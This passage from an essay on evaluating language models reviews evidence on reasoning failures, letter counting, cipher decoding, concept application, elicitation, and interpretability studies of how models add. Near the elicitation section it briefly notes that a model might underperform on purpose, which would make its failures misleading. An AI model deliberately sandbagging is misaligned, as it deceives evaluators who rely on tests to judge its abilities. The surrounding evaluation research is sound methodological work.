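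Shojaee and colleagues' own results support part of Lawsen's explanation. They had put the procedure for solving the puzzle into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of disks. Supplying the procedure should have helped if that was all the models lacked, so the difficulty was probably in carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues consider following a procedure step by step to be part of reasoning, while Lawsen dismisses it as "typing".

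Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task to isolate this ability. They gave a model a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 steps.

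Sinha and colleagues tested whether formatting errors explained the failures and found that they were not the main cause. They then edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the worse the model did at step 100. With no mistakes in the record, the model did much better, but still not as well as at the start. A model's errors therefore make further errors more likely, so the formula p^M, which treats moves as independent, overestimates how well a model will do once it has started making mistakes.

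Reasoning models did not show this effect. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single answer, compared with 432 for the next best model. Small gains in accuracy per step also matter a great deal in tasks this long. If errors are independent and p is the accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without error, which is about 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent.

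This is strong evidence that a model can master each step of a task and still fail the whole. But Sinha and colleagues had models add up numbers, which is a different task from the Tower of Hanoi, and they did not show that Apple's models had failed for this reason. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, came closer by using two of Apple's puzzles. They gave the model the solution strategy, showed it only the current position, and asked for one move at a time. Under these conditions, neither the length of the answer nor earlier mistakes can interfere with a move.

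In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were then fairly rare and evenly spread. With up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given move wrong in at most 8 per cent of attempts. Errors were more concentrated in the other puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the solver swaps two rows of n coloured pieces by sliding them and jumping over pieces of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Most moves led to almost no errors, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves differed between models.

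Length alone probably doesn't explain these failures, since each model had only one move to make and knew the strategy. But the failures don't show that the models were unable to make those moves. When Pushkin and Abbé asked for the next eight moves from the same position instead of one, both models got the hardest moves right more often, perhaps because a wrong move causes visible problems later.

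Pushkin and Abbé built this into a system that also compares several attempts and takes a vote when they disagree. With it, GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of puzzles with 17 pieces of each colour, which take 323 moves, although it never solved them one isolated move at a time. As with GPT-4 and its programs, the success is not entirely the model's, because the voting removes some of its mistakes.

Apple's critics were therefore right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, but wrong to blame output limits for the other failures. The explanation that the models knew the procedure but executed it unreliably has held up better, although it does not account for the errors on isolated moves. If it is correct, the failures are not evidence that the models misunderstand the Tower of Hanoi, but they still count against the models' ability to follow a long procedure without help.

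### Nested clauses

Explanations that blame the test have held up better in some smaller disputes. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people outperformed language models at choosing the correct verb in sentences with nested clauses. In "The keys that the man near the doors holds are old", for example, "are" must agree with "keys" and not with the nearer nouns.

As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. If this difference in preparation caused the gap, a few worked examples in the prompt should close it. The examples did close it, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

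Lampinen identified a specific difference between the two tests, and removing it had the effect he expected. The people had also had training, so the original comparison could not show that people had an ability the models lacked. This holds even if, as a critic could say, the examples taught the models something new.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

Models' failures at counting letters are usually explained by the fact that they receive tokens, not letters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives the strongest form of this explanation when it states that models cannot reason about the letters of "strawberry" because they receive only a number for each token. Yet it also reports that GPT-4 answers correctly if the user first asks it to list the letters in order and then to count the r's in that list. GPT-4 could not have listed the letters if the tokens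 had hidden them completely, so the explanation is false in its strongest form.

A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible. A model may encode which letters its tokens contain but not readily use that information when it counts. Listing the letters would then help because each one appears separately. But listing also splits the task into two easier steps, which would help a model that counts badly. The common wrong answer, 2, fits both explanations too. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", a model that misses the r in "str" will answer 2, and so will a model that identifies every letter but counts the double r in "berry" once.

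A better test changes the tokens but keeps the counting task the same. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) does this by writing strings in four formats, which the model receives as different tokens. It concludes that tokenization hinders even a model that can count perfectly. It also notes that GPT-4 often miscounted letters in words of three to ten characters when allowed to write out its reasoning, so extra steps do not help unless they make the individual letters explicit.

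Models can learn to work around the obstacle that tokens create. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered 3 without special prompting, although it took about 22 seconds, according to the primer.

### What the success of newer models shows

Newer models do much better on some of the puzzles in these disputes. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently produced plans that were as short as possible, or nearly so, in Blocks World, where the models Apple tested had collapsed. The model's written reasoning grew in proportion to plan length, as one would expect if it was working through the blocks one at a time.

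In November 2025, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* reported that even GPT-5-Thinking struggled with the 8-puzzle, in which the solver slides numbered tiles around a small frame. The models kept looping back to earlier positions, even when given a list of valid moves and told not to repeat themselves. Trouble working out which moves are allowed therefore doesn't explain their failures on this puzzle.

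Later successes refute claims about language models in general, but they don't prove that critics of earlier models were wrong. Gemini 3.0 Pro is a counterexample to any claim made in 2025 that no language model could ever plan well in Blocks World. Its success doesn't show that the test hid the same capacity in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Gemini has different parameters and different training, which may have included Apple's puzzles and the discussion of them. Gemini may have a capacity that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacked. Similarly, an adult's success at algebra doesn't show that she could do it when she was three.

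To find out whether the test caused an earlier failure, researchers have to keep the model the same and change the test, as Webb and colleagues did when they let GPT-4 run programs and then told it not to. They can do this only while the model is available. Lewis and Mitchell could not run some of their tests on GPT-3 because OpenAI had withdrawn it. The claim that GPT-3 failed Hodel and West's puzzles only because it could not count was testable in 2023, but researchers without access to the model can no longer test it.

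## What behaviour would show that a model lacks a capacity?

In 1904, many German scientists believed that a horse called Clever Hans could do arithmetic, because he tapped out the right answers with his hoof even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face. A defender might have said that this upset him, but Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer, which should make no difference to a horse that can add. Pfungst concluded that Hans was watching people's faces to see when to stop tapping.

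Melanie Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. It illustrates one of six principles for testing AI models, which Mitchell also published as an article in *AI Magazine* in 2026:

1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other things.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other ways of producing the same behaviour.
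3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability is robust and general.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the types of failure, and welcome negative results.

The last principle is the most relevant to missing capacities. If a model gets 88 per cent of a test right, Mitchell advises examining the 12 per cent it got wrong. As Stanovich and West found with logic puzzles, a pattern of wrong answers can rule out an excuse that could explain any one of them alone. Testers can often find such a pattern by comparing a model's answers under different conditions, so even someone who rejects human standards has reason to accept the pattern as evidence.

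### Errors that depend on how likely the answer is

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They expected this because the models are trained to predict the next word.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Anyone who applies the rule in reverse will decode a jumble of words as accurately as an ordinary sentence. But according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

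A defender of the model could blame tokenization, as with counting the r's in "strawberry". Tokenization may explain why GPT-4 often failed, but it should have made both kinds of message about equally hard. We would expect the large difference in difficulty if GPT-4 was partly guessing at plausible text.

These results count against the claim that GPT-4 could decode messages reliably whatever they said. It must still have decoded most of that 13 per cent, because guessing would almost never produce an unlikely sequence of words. A defender of the claim could argue that GPT-4 had the whole procedure but that a tendency to produce likely text overrode it, much as memorised answers spoiled the results of Nanda's network for clock arithmetic. This explanation is testable. If it is right, GPT-4 should often work out the correct letters when it decodes them one at a time, and then change them when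 it writes the final sentence.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason in steps. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

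McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare versions of them. For example, a letter shift of 13 is common on the internet, while a shift of 12 is rare. When the answers were very likely, o1 handled both shifts equally well, but with less likely answers it did better on the shift of 13. This comparison is less clean than the one between likely and unlikely answers, because 13 is half the alphabet. A solver who shifts the letters by 13 in the wrong direction still gets the right result, while the same mistake with a shift of 12 gives the wrong result.

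High scores can hide a difference of this kind. When forming acronyms, o1 was right every time with the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent of the time with the second letters, which is a much rarer task. But it used far more tokens on the rarer task. The preview of o1 dates from September 2024, and a current model might make too few mistakes on these ciphers to reveal a pattern. Testers would then need to use harder messages or measure effort instead of accuracy.

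### Correct definitions and wrong examples

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled in a missing word in a poem by rhyming "out" with "soft". When asked whether these words rhyme, it answered correctly that they do not. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, the fake façades of Russian legend. Their argument begins with exams for people.

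1. People misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways.
2. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have.
3. Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not.
4. So a model may answer all of those questions correctly and still misunderstand the concept.

The charge of anthropocentric bias also applies to someone who treats a model's exam result like a student's. They are using a human standard without justification, and in this case the standard overstates the model's ability.

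Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce its own examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models failed about 40 per cent of the time when producing or editing examples. They misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, which the researchers report as an error rate of 0.55 because they doubled the rate so that pure guessing would score 1.

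*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the doubling as a way of making the numbers look bigger. The post wrongly halves all three rates, since Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the one for judging examples. Its other complaints are stronger. It points out that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people for comparison, so they have little support for their claim that no human would give such a combination of answers. But a student who can define a sonnet and cannot recognise one still lacks the ability to apply the concept, even if many students are like this. The missing comparison therefore weakens the claim that models fail differently from people more than it weakens the claim that they fail.

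Auxiliary factors are harder to exclude. A model that knows what a rhyme scheme is may still fail to complete a rhyming poem, because it must also find a word that both rhymes and makes sense. Reasonable judges could also disagree with some of the answer key for the psychological biases, which consists of expert labels for 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

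A further test avoids the answer key. Mancoridis and colleagues asked a model to write an example of a concept, or something that was not an example, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. If the two responses conflict, at least one is wrong, whoever is right about the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in under 2 per cent. (These figures, too, are half the published ones.)

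A contradiction proves that the model made a mistake but not which capacity it lacks. GPT-4o could tell that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme, so its bad poem is evidence that it has trouble writing rhymes, not recognising them. A defender could add that GPT-4o had no chance to check its draft. If that explains the failure, models that reason before they answer should apply concepts better. The evidence for this is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, but it failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, against 36 per cent for V3.

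Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. Some answers were deliberately wrong, to catch models that approved everything. Even o3-mini gave an unexpected grade about a third of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also approve its own wrong answers. But they count every grading error as a misunderstanding, and some may be slips. Here too, a consistent pattern of errors would make slips a less likely explanation.

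### Correct answers with the wrong rule

Sometimes a model's successes are evidence that it lacks a capacity. ConceptARC is a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as above and below. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave the puzzles to three reasoning models and asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour.

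The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule, produced from a text version of the puzzle, was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid for the new case.

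The table gives results for models that could also run short programs.

| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

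People, who saw images, produced the correct grid 73 per cent of the time, and about 7 per cent of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. A researcher who looked only at the grids would conclude that o3 was slightly better than people with text and far worse with images. But the text score overstates how well o3 grasps the concepts, and the image score understates it.

Both errors arise because a correct grid depends on more than finding the intended rule. In text, the digits have an order that colours lack, so a model can sometimes get the right grid by using a numerical pattern the designers never intended. With images, the models often misjudged the size of the grid, so a model that had found the intended rule could still draw the wrong answer. Shortcuts therefore raise scores on text and trouble with vision lowers scores on images, though both versions are meant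 to test the same capacity.

The stated rules are useful evidence only if the models used them. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed from the stated rule. It did in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. Sorting the rules took judgement, but four people who independently sorted a sample of 192 agreed about 85 per cent of the time.

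The comparison with people is less secure. About 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to sort. If all of those were unintended, the figure for people would rise from 7 to 26 per cent, close to o3's. That is unlikely, since people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, and cells and numbers less often. But people never saw the puzzles as digits, and they might have used the same shortcuts if they had. Beger and colleagues accept this and reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction. The reply is sound, but their results still do not show that people would do better under the same conditions.

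An unintended rule also does not by itself show that a model lacks the capacity. A correct grid produced with such a rule is not evidence for the capacity, but the model might have found the intended rule on another attempt. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, they classified its rule the same way all three times for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles they could compare.

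Evidence that a model lacks a capacity must come from cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. Renumbering the colours can create such cases, because the intended rule still gives the same picture while a rule based on the order of the digits gives a different one. If a model kept following the digits under many numberings, even when the examples ruled this out, its defender would have to explain why the obstacle always led it to the shortcut.

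Accuracy has since risen in some newer models. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 66 per cent on concepts such as above and below, while the slightly larger but older Qwen3-32B scored 13 per cent. Accuracy alone cannot show how much of the gain came from finding the intended rules.

### Does the ability need eliciting or teaching?

If an obstacle such as an unfamiliar answer format is hiding an ability, a little training should be enough to remove it. Learning the ability from nothing should take far more. Researchers call the first case elicitation and the second teaching, and the amount of training needed can help to tell them apart. Neither the score before training nor the score after it is enough to do this, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it may both guess at first and both do well later.

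Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much a model has to learn in between. During training, the model sees one question at a time and assigns a probability p to the correct answer before it learns what that answer is. The cost of the answer is −log₂ p bits, which is 0 if the model was certain of it and grows as the model finds it more surprising. The excess description length is

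EDL = Σ (cost of each training answer − average cost of a new answer after training).

For example, suppose two models answer questions with four options, and both start by giving each option a probability of 0.25. Their loss on each question is then −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. We train both on the same 2,000 questions, after which both give the right answer to every new question a probability of 1, so their average loss on new questions is 0.

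| | Questions before the model stops guessing | Score before training | Score after training | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability hidden | 3 | 25% | 100% | 6 bits |
| Ability missing | 1,000 | 25% | 100% | 2,000 bits |

Real models improve more gradually, but *Bits That Count* reports the same kind of contrast in experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and in some cases a single example brought out much of what a model could do. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. A defender's claim can therefore be tested. If a model needs about as much training as a similar model known to lack the ability, the ability was probably not hidden behind a simple obstacle.

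*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many of a model's parameters training may change and measures how much of the gain from training all of them is still achieved. If a model scores 20 per cent before training and 80 per cent after training all its parameters, a score of 50 per cent is half the gain. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to half the gain, and training thousands to tens of thousands achieved 95 per cent of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. It is hard to see how training could fit a complex new skill into so little space, so most of what the model needed was probably there already.

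Success after a small amount of training is weaker evidence that a model already had a skill when the skill is simple. A rule such as "write the answer backwards" fits into 200 characters, so a model could learn it from nothing. Donoway and colleagues show that one well-chosen example can teach a learner a great deal if it eliminates all but one of the rules the learner was considering. With 1,024 equally likely rules, such an example removes 10 bits of uncertainty. They describe a model in that position as already containing the capability. A critic could fairly reply that a model may have the right rule among many candidates without being able to use it.

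Large amounts of training can also mislead. Much of a model's early improvement may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. They also prove that the measure depends on the training method, so a high figure may reflect inefficient training. Testers should train the model and the comparison model in the same way, and try more than one method before concluding that an ability is missing.

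If several good methods fail to bring out an ability in a model, and each has brought out the same ability in similar models, the model is much less likely to have it than one that failed a single prompt. A defender may still say that the ability is buried too deeply for any of these methods to reach. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after a model's release. A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case its failures would be weak evidence about what it can do.

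## If a model works in a non-human way, what could show that it lacks the capacity?

Suppose a model passes addition tests, but researchers find nothing inside it like the school method of carrying the one. Concluding from this alone that the model can't add would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. But someone who claims that the model can add still needs a standard that some processes would fail.

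### Can a process fail the test of generality?

In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) tie competence to the "generality and flexibility" of a system's computations. They give the example of a giant table of memorised sums, which fails this standard.

A high score on random 20-digit sums would rule out a lookup table. A model with billions of parameters could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but nothing could store the 10^40 sums of two numbers with up to 20 digits. A low score on long sums is harder to interpret. An eight-digit pocket calculator would also fail them because it can't hold numbers that long, even though it applies the same steps to every digit.

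Generality comes in degrees, so someone defending a capacity claim can narrow it after the model fails. Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise their concepts of capacities as they learn how models work. This is reasonable, but a defender could keep revising the concept of addition to fit whatever the model did. If the model failed above 99, they could redefine the capacity as "adding numbers below 100". Researchers can prevent this by stating the range of cases and the required accuracy before they look inside the model.

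The standard also excludes processes that succeed by coincidence. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a model that Eshuijs and colleagues trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The model did this reliably, but it used the names of actors who happened to appear in good or bad reviews. Swapping the name often reversed its classification. We don't need to know how people read reviews to see that this model cannot judge them, because an actor's name does not make a review favourable.

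### How language models add

Addition is a good test of the standard because several teams have studied it inside the same few models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models use a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They gave Llama3-8B and three other models problems such as "226 − 68 =". They then repeated each problem but replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. This method, activation patching, identified a circuit, a set of components that together do a task.

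To check the circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with an average and calculated

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score without it) / (score of the whole model − score without it).

Faithfulness is the correct answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) divided by the highest logit of any answer. The circuit's average was 0.96. This does not mean that the circuit alone got 96 per cent of problems right, since the correct answer's logit can be close to the highest without being the highest.

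Within the circuit, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for each operation. A neuron here is a unit whose activity is a single number, and a layer is one stage of the model's processing. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to simple patterns in the problems they responded to, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180. Their knockout experiments are better evidence, because almost any neuron could be matched to a pattern if there were enough patterns to choose from. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised answers.

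Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly process. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated a model's internal state for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a hand on a clock. The circle with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 distinguishes odd from even. On their account, the model combines the two numbers' positions on these circles to get the position of their sum.

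They tested this by giving GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then inserting either the model's internal state for the original number or an approximation of that state. The real state raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34, the nine-quantity approximation by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09.

The account also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. In an idealised version, each possible answer's score on a circle is the cosine of its angular distance from the true sum, and the model gives the answer with the highest total across all the circles. For 36 + 59, the totals are as follows.

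| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The strongest alternative to the correct sum differs from it by 10. More than 70 per cent of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such errors were no more likely when the last digits required a carry.

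They could not isolate the step that combines the two positions, and their account fitted Llama, the most accurate of the three models, less well than the other two. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. The results therefore support a general procedure for numbers below 100 but do not establish whether the models use one for larger numbers.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million units, called features, that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced which features activated which. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the one, so a model's own explanation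 can be a poor guide to its method. The tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published the successes, so the example shows that Claude can add this way but not how often it does.

### Can a collection of heuristics be a capacity?

Claude's two paths, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit, together determine the answer, though neither could alone. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is within 4 of the true sum, only one number in that range has the right last digit. Between 88 and 96, the only number ending in 5 is 95. Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for inferring that no sound process is at work because a crude rule is present. It is easy to make this mistake with Nikankin and colleagues' evidence, because a list of simple neurons does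 not show what the neurons compute together.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) worked out part of that joint computation in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of the layer. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. One, for instance, responds when an even number is added to an odd one. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

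The model that Feucht and colleagues studied uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes six months after August, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they transferred part of its internal state from this question to an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Memorised answers about months would not explain why 14 appeared. This reuse is good evidence of flexibility, although the study covered only one model.

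In the same experiment, Llama often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". Yet in 63 per cent of the transfers from questions it had got wrong, its internal state still contained the correct sum (30 in this example). Those failures count against its ability to convert sums into months rather than its ability to add.

We can also judge how general a model's method is without comparing it to people, by seeing how far the effects of a small change spread. Altering one entry in a table of sums changes the answer to only one sum. Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 could help with 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in different kinds of text, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to supply the year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for adding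 9 and 9, Claude answered 1998 instead. Claude has memorised sums of single digits, as many people have, but it applies them far beyond those cases.

Researchers do not yet agree on how these models add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for different digit positions and describes a unified understanding as still open. But most of the evidence points to a real capacity with a limited range. The models would have looked much more like lookup tables if each knockout had affected a single sum, or if the circles had fitted only the numbers used to find them.

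### Does a suppressed circuit count?

The models discussed so far mostly gave the right answers. A harder case is a model that gives wrong answers even though it contains a circuit that could produce the right ones. The standard example is Neel Nanda and colleagues' network for clock arithmetic, in which memorised answers interfered with a general circuit. That circuit turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, so it needs no extra step when a sum goes past the top of the clock.

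Nanda and colleagues could see the circuit forming because they isolated it, discarding everything in the network's output except the few frequencies that the finished circuit used. The remaining output began to fit the sums while the full network was still failing on new ones.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can run several circuits for this task at once. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a cruder circuit could worsen the performance of a general one. They present this as a possibility, so it is weaker evidence of suppression than Nanda's result.

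Millière and Rathkopf respond to the objection that such a competence is merely fragile by arguing that the general circuit is separable. This is a good reply for Nanda's network, because the isolated circuit did better than the whole network. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to keep because they had seen the finished network. If a model never overcomes the interference, researchers have no finished version to guide them and may select whichever parts give the right answers.

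Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, meaning how reliably that circuitry controls the output. A suppressed circuit can have depth without hold. Defenders and critics may therefore agree about how the network works and disagree only about whether "capacity" requires both, although a model needs both for its answers to be trustworthy.

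Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, looked for suppressed mechanisms in seven language models. Each model had to finish a line of code such as "print(str(str(123" with the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. All the models succeeded every time with one or two, but most did badly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never succeeded with four. In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) favoured the right answer almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent. When Rai and colleagues strengthened the most reliable components, accuracy in some models rose from 0 to around 100 per cent.

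This is weaker evidence of a hidden capacity than it seems. CodeLlama, which contained the general component, hardly needed help. GPT-2 Small had no component that reached 70 per cent on more than two of the four versions. The right answer also never changes within a version, so a component that always favours four parentheses would score 100 per cent on the last version without tracking anything, and strengthening it could raise the model's score there from 0 to 100 per cent.

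Rai and colleagues reduced this risk by giving priority to components that worked on several versions. They also found that the models' general coding ability did not decline, though it probably would have if they had simply pushed the models towards extra parentheses. A single fixed adjustment that gave the right answer in all four versions and in new kinds of code would be more convincing.

A network that predicts Manhattan taxi routes provides a stronger case. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that its predictions sometimes implied impossible streets and that it did badly after forced detours. They concluded that it had come nowhere near recovering the street map. Queloz and Beckmann report that they and a colleague later found an accurate map inside the network and traced the errors to the process that locates the taxi on the map. Their explanation identifies a particular fault, so other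 researchers can check whether repairing it removes the errors. But even if they are right, the network still cannot navigate unusual routes reliably.

### Can researchers find a circuit in anything?

Evidence from inside a model would be weak if researchers could always find the kind of circuit they wanted. This is a concern because Maxime Méloux and colleagues reported in 2025 that several incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour, and Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible mapping can find an algorithm even in an untrained network.

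A mistake in addition illustrates the first problem. An answer that is 10 too low could come from a forgotten carry, from the circles with T = 2, 5 and 10 outweighing the one with T = 100, or from a rough estimate that was too low. Researchers cannot tell from the error alone which explanation is right. They need to test something the explanations predict differently, such as whether the error is more common when the sum requires a carry.

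Sometimes several circuits can explain the same behavior because the model contains all of them. Queloz and Beckmann describe a study in which Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task with the rest switched off, while discouraging the search from reusing connections. They found several sets with little overlap. It is therefore risky to infer that a model lacks a capacity because one known circuit is inactive, since another may be performing the task. But choosing connections is a kind of training. There are about 10^301 ways to keep or discard each of 1,000 connections, and a powerful search might assemble a circuit that the model never uses.

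The second problem is that researchers need a mapping to translate a network's activity into the steps of an algorithm, and the mapping may do the calculation itself. Suppose an untrained network scrambles two numbers but does not erase them. A mapping that can perform any calculation could recover the numbers, add them, and label the result "the network's sum".

A similar problem affects probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a model's activity. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used probes to measure linguistic competence and found that it differed from performance. Training the models to follow instructions improved their performance but hardly changed this measure of competence. The result fits the idea of a hidden capacity, but a successful probe shows only that information is present. Millière and Rathkopf themselves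 warn that researchers can decode a feature or circuit that contributes little to what the network does.

Four controls make it possible for such a search to fail:

1. **Try the method where it should find nothing.** Researchers can repeat the search on an untrained network of the same design. If it finds the algorithm there too, finding it in the trained model means little. In a related check, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their circles to numbers in a random order, and the result had no causal effect on the answers.
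2. **Limit the mapping in advance.** Feucht and colleagues allowed only linear mappings to at most 16 dimensions, which leaves much less room for the mapping to do the calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted their approximation to 80 per cent of the numbers and tested it on the rest.
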